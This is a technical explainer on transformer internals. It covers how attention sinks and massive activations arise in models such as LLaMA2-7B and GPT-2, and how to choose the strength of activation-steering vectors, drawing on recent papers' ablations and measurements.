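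In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie much closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other tokens, so the sink receives a higher score than other tokens for almost any query. In other heads, the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys, so the same token is a sink in one head and not in another. In Llama models, rotary position embeddings also rotate each query relative to the key according to the distance between the tokens, so the gap in scores is steady but not exactly constant.

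Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured these scores in LLaMA2-7B. From layer 3 onwards, just after the massive activations appear, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. The average score for those tokens is slightly positive, while many scores among other tokens are negative.

Softmax turns such a gap into a large share. If the sink's score exceeds the scores of $n$ other tokens by $\Delta$, its share is

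$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n}$$

A gap of 6.3 gives the sink about 90% of the attention when there are 63 other tokens, but only about 12% when there are 4,095. The gap would have to grow to 10.5 for the sink to keep 90% in the longer text. This is probably one reason why the sink ratio falls with length.

The gap comes from the key's direction, not its length. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys are much shorter than those of other tokens, although its residual stream vector is much longer. Their cosine similarity with the queries is high enough to outweigh the difference in key length.

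If sinks depend on separating one key from the rest, heads with more dimensions should form them more easily. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested this in their 7-billion-parameter models. Increasing the query and key dimension of each head from 8 to 128 raised the sink ratio from 4.1% to 46.0%. This also increased the model's total attention capacity, but the ratio still rose when they held that total fixed by using fewer, wider heads.

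### An implicit bias in the attention output

A sink token's value vector is as constant as its key. Mingjie Sun and colleagues split the attention output of LLaMA2-7B at each token into two parts, one from the sink tokens and one from all others. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the part from the sinks, "Summer" and the first full stop, was nearly identical at every token, and it was very similar for other prompts. The sinks thus add roughly the same vector at every token, as an explicit bias term would.

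If models use massive activations to build this bias, supplying one directly should make them unnecessary. Mingjie Sun and colleagues gave each head of a GPT-2 model a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ that every token could attend to:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top \; k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

They also trained a standard GPT-2 and one with an extra learned token at the start of each text. All three performed equally well. The standard model and the model with the extra token developed massive activations, while the model with the explicit bias did not.

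Gu and colleagues tested the two halves of the design separately to find which one matters. The table shows the share of heads with a sink at the added bias or token, and at the first real token.

| Addition to each head | Sink at the addition | Sink at the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned token at the start of the text | 74.1% | 0% | 3.72 |
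| Learned key and value | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | none | 17.5% | 3.73 |

A learned key with a value of zero absorbs the sink completely and also removes the massive activations. Attention to such a key adds nothing to the output, so these models need only a place to send attention, not the constant vector that Mingjie Sun and colleagues observed. When Gu and colleagues instead fixed the value to a vector with a large norm, the sink moved back to the first token, whose value the model could learn to keep small.

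### A way for a head to do nothing

This suggests that attending to a token with a tiny value vector lets a head stay inactive until its output is useful.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large update when it attends to the apostrophe and nearly none when it attends to the start marker.

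If softmax creates the need for this arrangement, sinks should disappear when attention shares no longer have to sum to one. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token separately. The sink ratio fell from 18.2% to 0.4%, and the loss was slightly lower (3.70 compared with 3.73). When they divided the sigmoid scores by their sum, which restores the constraint, the ratio rose to 30.2%. In a model with one billion parameters, sigmoid attention cut the ratio from 45.1% to 2.5% and left no massive activations, though the loss was slightly higher (3.10 compared with 3.07).

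But the constraint alone does not produce sinks. Gu and colleagues found that sinks also depend on enough training data and effective optimisation, and that models trained with very small attention windows don't develop them.

### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that inactive heads benefit the whole model by limiting what they call over-mixing. Each attention block averages information from several tokens, and doing this over many layers can make the tokens' residual streams too similar to distinguish.

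They measure mixing by how strongly a small change to one token's embedding affects another token's final stream. The change travels along chains of attention shares, one per layer. Their upper bound on the effect multiplies the shares along each chain and adds up the products. If two heads in successive layers each give half their attention to the token that passes on the change, the product is 0.25. If both send most of their attention to a sink and only 5% to that token, the product is 0.0025. The bound treats the shares as fixed, so it leaves out how the change affects them.

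Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a text given to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on every token at every layer. When they removed the start marker, the effect spread much further and attention became more evenly distributed. This fits the account, but removing the marker does more than take away a sink. Gemma 2 9B performs much worse without the marker, and if Gemma 7B does too, the effect might have spread further for other reasons.

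The bound suggests that larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues report that about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B have strong sinks, and that the Llama 3.1 family and their own training runs support both predictions. The evidence on size is mixed, because Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found that larger models had more sinks only in the Pythia family.

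Evidence on text length is also mixed. Length had little effect when Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on texts of up to 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. The sink ratios were 42.1%, 46.3% and 46.0%.

### Favouring nearby tokens

Shangwen Sun and colleagues propose instead that sinks help heads concentrate on short-range context. They observed that heads with sinks put most of their remaining attention on tokens close to the query. A head that uses only the last few tokens can put the rest of its attention on the first token, so distant tokens have little influence.

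To test this, they kept the texts at 4,096 tokens but computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, so the model never had to predict a token from a short context. The sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%. When the loss covered only positions 2,048 to 4,096, the ratio fell to 1.2%.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues state that they compute the sink ratio on 64-token texts throughout, which makes these figures harder to interpret. If this includes the models trained only on late positions, the ratio measures them at text lengths where no training loss applied. Their heads might still send much of their attention to the first token in longer texts.

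### Separating sinks from massive activations

These context-length runs come from the same set of 7-billion-parameter training runs that showed how feed-forward design and weight decay affect massive activations. The table lists the results most relevant to whether sinks and massive activations depend on each other.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
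| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with inputs normalised only for queries and keys (QKNorm) | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each channel, computed from the stream | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Their sink ratio counts sinks anywhere in the first half of the text, including at full stops as well as the first token. Even so, the baseline's 46.0% is only half of what Gu and colleagues report for the released LLaMA2-7B, which was trained on far more text. Doubling the training tokens to 200 billion raised the ratio to 63.3%, while the largest activation halved.

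Sandwich normalisation cuts the largest activation by a factor of seven and hardly affects the sinks. This doesn't settle whether sinks depend on massive activations, because the remaining value of 520 can still dominate a stream. The full stop in LLaMA2-7B has massive activations of only 802 and 477, yet its normalised vector matches the first token's. Even a value of 92 would account for 77% of the squared length of a stream whose other coordinates have a combined norm of 50. Shangwen Sun and colleagues don't report the ordinary norms in these models, so it is unclear whether the sink tokens in the sandwich runs still had sparse normalised vectors.

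DynamicTanh applies a scaled tanh function to each coordinate separately, so a massive activation cannot produce a sparse vector by shrinking the other coordinates. The sink ratio was still higher than in the baseline, and Shangwen Sun and colleagues saw in the attention patterns that heads still used the first token as a fixed reference. A transformer can therefore form sinks without massive activations.

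Larger activations can also occur with fewer sinks. The model that computed its loss only at late positions had ten times the baseline's largest activation but far fewer sinks, at least as measured. Removing weight decay also more than tripled the largest activation but lowered the sink ratio to 33.8%. In the smaller models of Gu and colleagues, moderate weight decay likewise increased the number of sinks.

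Gu and colleagues found a related separation in a post-norm model, which had attention sinks but no massive activations in the residual stream after normalisation. Its sink ratio was 13.5%, compared with 18.2% for pre-norm. The post-norm block still produced massive activations just before normalisation, which prevented them from persisting in the stream.

These results come from models trained from the start with a changed design, which can learn to produce the same behaviour in another way. They don't imply that an already trained Llama model, where the head's fixed key depends on the two large coordinates, would keep its sinks if someone removed its massive activations. The ablations and the analysis of trained models are compatible if pre-norm models usually form sinks through massive activations but can also form them in other ways.

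### Gates as a replacement for sinks

If attention sinks let a head do nothing, a model that can switch heads off directly shouldn't need them. Gated attention provides this control by multiplying the attention output by learned factors. A 2025 design by Qiu and colleagues had already reduced both sinks and massive activations. Shangwen Sun and colleagues followed that design and varied what the gate depends on.

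| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per channel, computed from the stream | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One factor per head, computed from the stream | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One factor for all heads, computed from the stream | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| One factor per channel, the same for every input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Computed from the token's position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
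| Computed from the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Gates nearly eliminate attention sinks only if they depend on the current residual stream and act on each head separately. A fixed gate can weaken a head everywhere but can't switch it on for one token and off for the next. A single gating factor shared by all heads can change with the context but can't silence one head while another works. Sinks can switch individual heads on and off from token to token, which supports the view that they act as a gate that softmax attention otherwise lacks.

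The gated models matched the baseline's perplexity, so ordinary prediction doesn't depend on sinks. Each result comes from a model trained on 100 billion tokens, which is too few to tell whether gates would have the same effect or drawbacks in a released model trained on trillions.

### Gradient sinks

Because of normalisation, the size of a massive activation matters little in the forward pass. In LLaMA2-7B, the values 2,622 and 802 lead to the same normalised coordinate, so tripling the norm of the first token's residual stream barely changes the next block's input. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) offer a reason for the larger norm. They argue that attention sinks concentrate gradients on one token during training, and that massive activations dampen those gradients.

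Attention shares carry values forward and gradients backward. If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output for token $t$, the gradient at the value vector of token $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

where $a_{ts}$ is the share that token $t$ gives to token $s$. Suppose 64 tokens each send half their attention to the first token and 1% to some other token, and their gradients share a common part $\mu$. The first token then receives $32\mu$ from them and the other token $0.64\mu$, which is 50 times less.

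Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. They compared the gradient at the first token's normalised residual stream with the average over the next 31 tokens in models they trained themselves and in Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100. Most of the excess came through the value vectors and a smaller part through the keys.

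This gradient must pass back through RMSNorm to reach the stream, and the derivative of RMSNorm is proportional to $\sqrt{d}/\|h\|$. In LLaMA2-7B, this factor is 0.021 for the first token, which has a norm of about 3,044, and 3.4 for an ordinary token with a norm of 19. The first token's large norm thus weakens the gradient about 160-fold relative to an ordinary token. In their own models, Chen and colleagues found that the tokens with the most amplified gradients also had the strongest damping, so the gradient in the stream itself changed little from layer to layer.

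To test whether the gradients cause the massive activations, they built an alternative damper called V-scale, which shrinks short value vectors:

$$\hat v = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + C}\; v$$

Here $C$ is a positive number learned for each head. Sink tokens have unusually short value vectors, so V-scale strongly reduces the gradients flowing back through them, while gradients through long value vectors stay nearly intact. V-scale doesn't affect queries or keys, which determine the attention shares. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the median gradient ratio fell from 40.3 to 5.6. The sinks remained and were slightly stronger in some layers, but the norm of the first token's residual stream fell markedly.

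V-scale also changes the values in the forward pass, which could have caused the drop in massive activations. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control that used ordinary value vectors in the forward pass and applied the V-scale derivative only to the gradients. Its massive activations shrank in the same way, while substantial sinks remained. Because the forward computation was unchanged, this is the strongest evidence that gradients help determine the size of massive activations.

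The account also fits the experiments with explicit biases. When the sink is a learned key with a value of zero, the concentrated gradient goes to that key's parameters rather than to a token's residual stream. An extra token at the start of the text has a residual stream, and models with such a token keep their massive activations.

The run in which Shangwen Sun and colleagues restricted the loss to late positions is harder to reconcile with the gradient-pressure explanation. It had fewer sinks, which should mean less gradient pressure, but its largest activation rose tenfold. The conflict would disappear if the 64-token measurement missed sinks that appear in longer texts. Chen and colleagues trained models of at most one billion parameters, all with Llama-like designs, and they don't rule out contributions from the optimiser, the training data or numerical precision.

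The gradient damping and implicit bias explanations can both be true. Implicit bias explains how a trained model uses a residual stream dominated by a few coordinates, and gradient damping explains why training makes those coordinates much larger than this use requires.

The one-billion-parameter model with V-scale performed about as well as its baseline on standard tests, scoring 51.3% on HellaSwag, for example, compared with the baseline's 51.6%. It was better in every setting at retrieving one of several facts hidden in a long text, scoring 62.0% at 8,192 tokens compared with 48.3% for the baseline. Results on harder tests with a single hidden fact were mixed.

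### A different circuit in GPT-2

The fixed key in Llama models is not the only way to build a sink. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. GPT-2 differs from Llama in two relevant ways. It adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and each head adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to its queries. The score that token $t$ gives to token $j$ therefore includes the term

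$$b_Q \cdot (W_K^\top x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the stream of token $j$. This term doesn't depend on $t$, so it raises or lowers the score of token $j$ equally for every query. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that it is far larger for the first token than for any other.

The first token's term is large because of its position vector. The first layer's feed-forward block turns that vector into massive activations at a few coordinates, and $W_K$ maps those coordinates to a direction that matches $b_Q$. To test each part of this mechanism, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed it during the forward pass and measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of a text to the first token. They used 300 samples of prose, maths and code, each cut to 40 tokens.

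| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 25.1% |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 1.7% |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Swap their raw position vectors after the first layer has processed them | 55.7% |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 56.1% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 28.3% |
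| Zero the three columns of the key matrices at the massive coordinates | 36.7% |
| Zero three random columns | 56.3% |

The sink depends on the position signal, not the token's identity. It also depends partly on massive activations: removing the three massive-activation coordinates from the keys reduces attention to the sink by about a third, while removing three random coordinates has no effect. Other coordinates must also contribute, since two thirds of the attention remains.

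Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains sinks across architectures, because models that lack any one of these parts still develop them. Other evidence supports this. Llama models develop sinks but have no query bias in this sense. Gu and colleagues trained a model without any position information, and 20.4% of its heads had a sink, compared with 18.2% for the same model with rotary embeddings. Shangwen Sun and colleagues replaced every feed-forward block with an attention block and still measured a sink ratio of 73.9%.

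GPT-2 and Llama still share one step, in which the key matrices read a few very large coordinates of the first token. The DynamicTanh model lacks this step because its largest activation was only 153 and its substitute for normalisation could not produce a sparse vector. Methods for removing sinks from trained models may therefore have to differ between architectures. For example, setting the query bias to zero more than halves the attention to the first token in GPT-2, but Llama models have no query bias.

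## Choosing the magnitude of a steering vector

Activation addition changes a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding a steering vector to the residual stream while the model runs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes this vector by running the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Anger" and "Calm", and taking the difference between their residual streams at one layer. It then multiplies the vector by an injection coefficient and adds the result to the stream at the same layer when the model processes a new prompt. Researchers find both the coefficient and the layer by trial and error, and middle layers tend to work best. Many later methods average the difference over hundreds of examples and add the same vector at every token the model generates.

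### The angle an added vector produces

The next block reads a normalised copy of the stream, so a steering vector affects that block only by turning the stream. Let $\hat v$ be the steering vector scaled to length one and $r$ its relative strength, so that the new stream is

$$h' = h + r\|h\|\,\hat v$$

If $\hat v$ is at right angles to $h$, the two vectors form the short sides of a right triangle. The stream turns by $\arctan(r)$ and becomes $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ times as long. If the cosine between them is $c$, the turn $\varphi$ and the change in length follow from

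$$\tan\varphi = \frac{r\sqrt{1-c^2}}{1+rc}, \qquad \frac{\|h'\|}{\|h\|} = \sqrt{1+r^2+2rc}$$

Adding the steering vector at $r = 0.5$ rotates a residual stream perpendicular to it by 27°, and one with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to it by 24°.

| Relative strength $r$ | Turn (right angles) | New norm / old norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.005 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 |
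| 2 | 63° | 2.24 |
| 10 | 84° | 10.05 |

For small $r$, the steering vector turns the stream by about $57r$ degrees, as the LayerNorm derivative predicts. For larger $r$, the angle levels off, because adding a vector at right angles to the stream can't turn it by more than 90°.

### Why a coefficient does not transfer

How far a steering vector turns the residual stream depends on the norms of both, and a raw coefficient accounts for neither. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that using raw vectors with raw coefficients therefore injects an amount that varies unpredictably between concepts and models. The paper instead scales every steering vector to length one and multiplies it by a fixed fraction of the stream's norm at the steered layer.

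Within one model, norm growth alone can make a steering vector of fixed norm turn the stream much less at later layers. If the stream in GPT-2 XL has norm 100 at layer 5, growth of 4.5% per layer brings it to 488 at layer 41. A steering vector of norm 50 then turns the stream by 27° at layer 5 but only 6° at layer 41.

Differences between models can be larger. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered three models with directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break the stream into many candidate features. It matched the range of coefficients to the mean norm of the prompt tokens at the steered layer.

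| Model | Mean norm | Largest coefficient | Relative strength | Turn (right angles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,577 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 32° |
| Gemma | 772 | 400 | 0.52 | 27° |
| Llama | 35 | 10 | 0.29 | 16° |

The largest coefficient used for Llama, 10, would turn Qwen's stream by less than half a degree.

### Why very large coefficients can still give fluent text

In 2023, the researchers who developed activation addition tested extreme coefficients on GPT-2 XL. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector they added before layer 20 had roughly the same norm as the residual stream there, so the coefficient was close to the relative strength. The text was angry but readable at a coefficient of 10 and still fluent at 2,000. By the formula, raising the coefficient from 10 to 2,000 turns the stream only about 6° further, from 84° to almost exactly 90°.

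At the steered tokens, later blocks still write vectors of roughly the usual size, which can barely change the direction of a residual stream whose norm is 2,000 times its normal value. Another researcher examined these tokens with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer, and found that the predictions there no longer changed after layer 20.

Those predictions were useless, but this didn't matter because the steering vector covered only two tokens near the start of the prompt, and the prompt itself supplied the tokens that came next. The remaining tokens receive information from the steered ones only through attention, which computes keys and values from normalised streams. They receive the steering vector's direction without its length, so a coefficient of 2,000 affects them in nearly the same way as a coefficient of 10.

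The same researchers also tried a vector made from sentences about weddings, and it ruined the output at a coefficient of only 100. They could not explain the difference. One likely reason is that the longer of the two wedding sentences had seven words and the prompt had eight, so the vector overwrote most of the prompt.

This loophole closes when a method steers every generated token. Each new token then comes from a steered stream, and as the coefficient $\alpha$ grows, every such stream approaches the direction $\hat v$. The logits approach

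$$W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\hat v)$$

where $W_{\text{out}}$ is the output matrix. This expression doesn't contain the prompt, so the model draws every token from one fixed distribution. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a large-coefficient limit of this kind for transformers, along with results on how smaller coefficients change the probability of the concept and the loss.

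### What each parametrisation holds constant

Researchers set the strength in several ways, which agree for one token but differ for the next. Write the stream as

$$h = \|h\|\left(c\,\hat v + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\hat p\right)$$

where $\hat p$ is the unit direction of the part of the stream at right angles to $\hat v$. Suppose token A has norm 100 and a cosine of 0 with the steering direction, while token B has norm 200 and a cosine of 0.2. The table sets every method so that token A ends with a cosine of 0.45, which takes an added vector of norm 50 or a turn of 27°. The last two columns show what the same setting does to token B.

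| Method | New stream | Held constant | B's cosine | B's norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient | $h + \alpha\hat v$ | Length of the added vector | 0.42 | 216 |
| Relative strength per token | $h + r\|h\|\hat v$ | Added length as a share of the stream's | 0.58 | 241 |
| Target projection | $h + (t - h\cdot\hat v)\hat v$ | Component along $\hat v$ | 0.25 | 202 |
| Target cosine | $h + \alpha_h\hat v$ | Final cosine | 0.45 | 219 |
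| Rotation to a target cosine | $\|h\|(\gamma\hat v + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,\hat p)$ | Final cosine and norm | 0.45 | 200 |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | $\|h\|(\cos\theta'\,\hat v + \sin\theta'\,\hat p)$ | Angle turned and norm | 0.62 | 200 |

In the fourth row, each token gets its own coefficient,

$$\alpha_h = \|h\|\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right)$$

and in the last row $\theta'$ is the token's original angle to $\hat v$ minus the chosen turn, with a minimum of zero.

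A fixed coefficient has less effect when the residual stream norm is larger. A relative strength, which scales the steering vector with the norm, removes that dependence but applies the same strength whether or not a token's activation already points towards the concept. A target cosine is the most precise setting, but it can also steer an activation away from the concept if its cosine starts above the target.

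Some methods combine these settings. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) adds a fixed vector, rescales the result to the residual stream's original norm, and keeps the component along the steering direction within a chosen range.

### Testing the angle and the norm separately

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the norm of the stream, so an ordinary coefficient sweep can't show which change matters. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models: two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, and Gemma 2 9B. At three quarters of each model's depth, they steered towards truthfulness (TruthfulQA), positive sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and non-toxic language (CivilComments). Each steering direction was the difference between the average streams for 256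 positive and 256 negative examples.

The first experiment tested where the model stores the concept. Linear classifiers were trained to tell positive from negative examples using the full residual stream, the stream scaled to length one, or the norm alone. Scaling the stream to length one changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Classifiers using the norm alone were between 45% and 58% accurate, close to guessing.

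To compare steering methods fairly, Aparin and Gaintseva matched them by the cosine between the steered residual stream and the steering direction instead of by coefficient. Methods that set the cosine token by token used targets of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For methods with one setting for all tokens, they searched for the coefficient or angle that gave the same average cosine. If the stream starts at right angles to the steering direction, the four targets correspond to relative strengths of 0.10, 0.31, 0.58 and 0.98.

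They measured success on each concept's own task, and fluency loss by perplexity on 200 WikiText passages. To isolate the effect of the norm, they rotated each stream to the target cosine and then multiplied its length by a factor $\beta$. The table shows averages over models and datasets, with perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

| Target cosine | Perplexity, $\beta = 0.9$ | Perplexity, $\beta = 1.0$ | Perplexity, $\beta = 1.2$ | Task gain, $\beta = 1.0$ | Task gain, $\beta = 1.2$ |
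|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 points | 4.8 points |

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the norm controls the stability of the text. The evidence for the first claim is good, since the task gain depends strongly on the target cosine and only weakly on $\beta$.

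However, the angle also causes most of the loss of fluency. With the norm unchanged, raising the target from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies perplexity by about 89. The best choice of $\beta$ at 0.7 lowers perplexity by a factor of 1.8, which still leaves the model unusable. A target of 0.3 already gives most of the available task gain, and at that target $\beta$ changes perplexity by only 4%.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer stream has more capacity for information other than the concept. A simpler possible explanation is geometric. Rotating to a cosine of 0.7 at a fixed norm shrinks everything else in the stream to 71% of its size, so later writes of the usual size outweigh it more easily. Setting $\beta$ to 1.2 raises this to 86%, and plain addition leaves it at 100%. No experiment in the study separates these explanations.

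The study used one layer per model and one way of building steering directions, so the best target could differ elsewhere.

### Whether to restore the norm

Methods that restore the norm assume that the model works best when each stream keeps its usual norm. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) support this by showing that the norm of the last prompt token had a standard deviation of only 2.5% to 7.3% of its mean in four models. They therefore move the stream along a sphere and restore its original norm. Their method outperformed earlier ones in nearly all tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and detoxification.

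Neither result shows that restoring the norm helps. If norms are nearly constant, lengthening every stream by the same factor keeps them nearly constant. The method also adapts the direction to each prompt and weakens the steering on prompts unlike its training examples, so the improvement could come from those features.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* reports a more direct comparison on reducing toxicity and on steering towards fear and sadness. Turning on its methods for preserving fluency gave a consistent and sizeable benefit. But norm restoration and the limit on the projection seem to have been turned on together, so the limit may account for most of the benefit.

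Comparisons by Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that preserving the norm matters little. Adding a fixed vector and then restoring the norm gave nearly the same perplexity and task scores as adding the vector alone. Rotation by a fixed angle also preserves the norm, but at large angles it had much higher perplexity than the rescaled addition. The norm can't explain this gap because both methods preserve it, and Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the gap to how each method distributes the rotation across tokens. When they set the same target cosine at every token, plain addition was much more stable at high targets than rotation with the norm restored.

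Restoring the stream's norm after adding a steering vector makes little difference at moderate strengths. A vector with a relative strength of 0.3 at right angles to the stream lengthens it by 4.4%, and the next block receives the same normalised input whether or not the norm is restored. At a relative strength of 1, the stream grows by 41%, and restoring the norm matters more.

The assumption of a nearly constant norm also fails in some models. In Gemma 2 9B, Aparin and Gaintseva found that the norm's standard deviation at the last prompt token ranged from 17% to 88% of its mean, depending on the texts. They attribute this to where the model applies normalisation.

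### Relative strengths in recent sweeps

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) scales the added vector to a fraction of each steered token's norm and tests fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It compares plain difference-of-means vectors with vectors filtered to remove variation shared with other concepts, such as topic or writing style.

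Xenos and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. For the filtered vectors, the best strength had a median of 0.6 and was between 0.5 and 0.8 for 41 concepts. For the plain vectors, it ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 and was 0.1 for 16 concepts. A best strength of 0.1 probably means that no strength produced the concept without spoiling the text. The right strength therefore depends on the quality of the vector as well as on the model and layer. They also picked each strength by its score on the evaluation data, so the chosen values are somewhat optimistic.

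A strength of 0.6 corresponds to a target cosine of about 0.5, where Aparin and Gaintseva measured an eightfold rise in perplexity. The two findings can both hold, because perplexity on WikiText measures how badly the steered model predicts text unrelated to the concept, whereas Xenos and colleagues scored the text that the model wrote. They also steered Llama at layer 15 of 32 instead of layer 24.

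Xenos and colleagues write that relative strength has the same meaning at every layer and in every model, which is true of the size of the addition but not of how much later blocks change the steered stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, the early layers write vectors that are large compared with the stream, and the later ones mostly don't, so later blocks can change a stream steered at an early layer more than one steered at a late layer with the same $r$.

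Steered text that reads well at first can also deteriorate as a conversation continues. Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations at their chosen steering strengths. With plain difference-of-means vectors, the share of fluent replies fell from 65% in the first three turns to 13% in the last three. With filtered vectors, it fell from 98% to 83%.

### Limiting the change to everything else

Even at a fixed angle, a researcher can choose which other parts of the stream to disturb. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat this as an optimisation problem. They scale the stream $h$ to length one and look for the new stream $x$ that minimises

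$$(x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h) \quad\text{with}\quad \|x\| = 1,\; \hat v\cdot x = \gamma$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ sets the penalty for a change in each direction. Nguyen and colleagues estimate it from ordinary text as the average of $hh^\top$, so the penalty is larger in directions that the model uses heavily. If the penalty is the same in all directions, the solution is the shortest rotation towards $\hat v$.

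Suppose $\hat v = (1,0,0)$, $h = (0, 0.8, 0.6)$ and the target cosine is 0.5. The shortest rotation gives $(0.5, 0.69, 0.52)$. If squared changes in the second coordinate are weighted 100 times as heavily as those in the others, the weighted sum of squared changes is 1.41. The alternative $(0.5, 0.8, 0.33)$ keeps the second coordinate fixed and reduces the sum to 0.32, although it moves the stream further.

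Nguyen and colleagues found that the correlation between this measure of damage and accuracy in Qwen2.5 14B was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. The optimisation added 0.9% to 4% overhead when running the model.

Aparin and Gaintseva provide independent evidence that moving the stream harms the model's output more in some directions than in others. They held the norm and the cosine with the steering direction fixed and moved the rest of the stream by 0.2 radians. Perplexity rose by 32% to 43% along directions in which streams vary most, but by 15% to 21% along random directions, with only two test cases for each kind of direction. They also found that the shortest rotation was nearly always better than the alternatives they tried, though they didn't search for the least harmful direction as Nguyen and colleagues do.

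Massive activations can distort $\Sigma$. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's squared norm is about 25,000 times that of an ordinary token. If $\Sigma$ were computed from the raw residual streams of 512-token texts, the first token would account for about 98% of the total squared norm, so the method would mostly protect two coordinates. Excluding tokens with massive activations, or first scaling every residual stream vector to unit length, avoids this.

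### The first token

Scaling the steering vector to each token's norm works badly at a token with massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's norm is about 3,040 and an ordinary token's is about 19, so a relative strength of 0.5 adds a vector of norm 1,520 to the first token and one of norm 9.5 to an ordinary token. This turns both residual streams by 27°, but the model depends on the first token's direction staying nearly the same for every text. Many heads send most of their attention to the first token, so the steering vector would change their outputs through their value matrices. A fixed coefficient of 9.5 would turn the first token by only 0.2°.

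The methods that set a target cosine or rotate by a fixed angle have the same problem, because they also turn every token regardless of its norm. Aparin and Gaintseva tested rotation by a fixed angle, and if they also applied it at the first token of each passage, this could explain part of its high perplexity.

Using the mean norm as a common scale causes a different error. In a ten-token prompt with one first token of norm 3,040, the mean is 321. A nominal strength of 0.5 then adds a vector of norm 160, more than eight times the norm of an ordinary token's residual stream, and turns that stream by 83°. In a 512-token text, the mean is 25, and the same nominal strength turns the stream by 33°.

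*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* ran into an error of this kind. The mean norm of 1,577 for Qwen covered all prompt tokens, including the chat template, but generated tokens had a mean norm of only about 840. A coefficient of −1,000 therefore made the steered streams 1.57 times as long as before, instead of the expected 1.18, which corresponds to a turn of about 50° instead of 32°. Massive activations in the template tokens probably raised the prompt mean.

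One way to limit the variation in norm across steered tokens is to steer only the last prompt token and the tokens generated after it, as Dalili and colleagues do. In Qwen2.5 7B, Aparin and Gaintseva found that the standard deviation of the norm was 479% of the mean across all prompt tokens, but 11% across generated ones.

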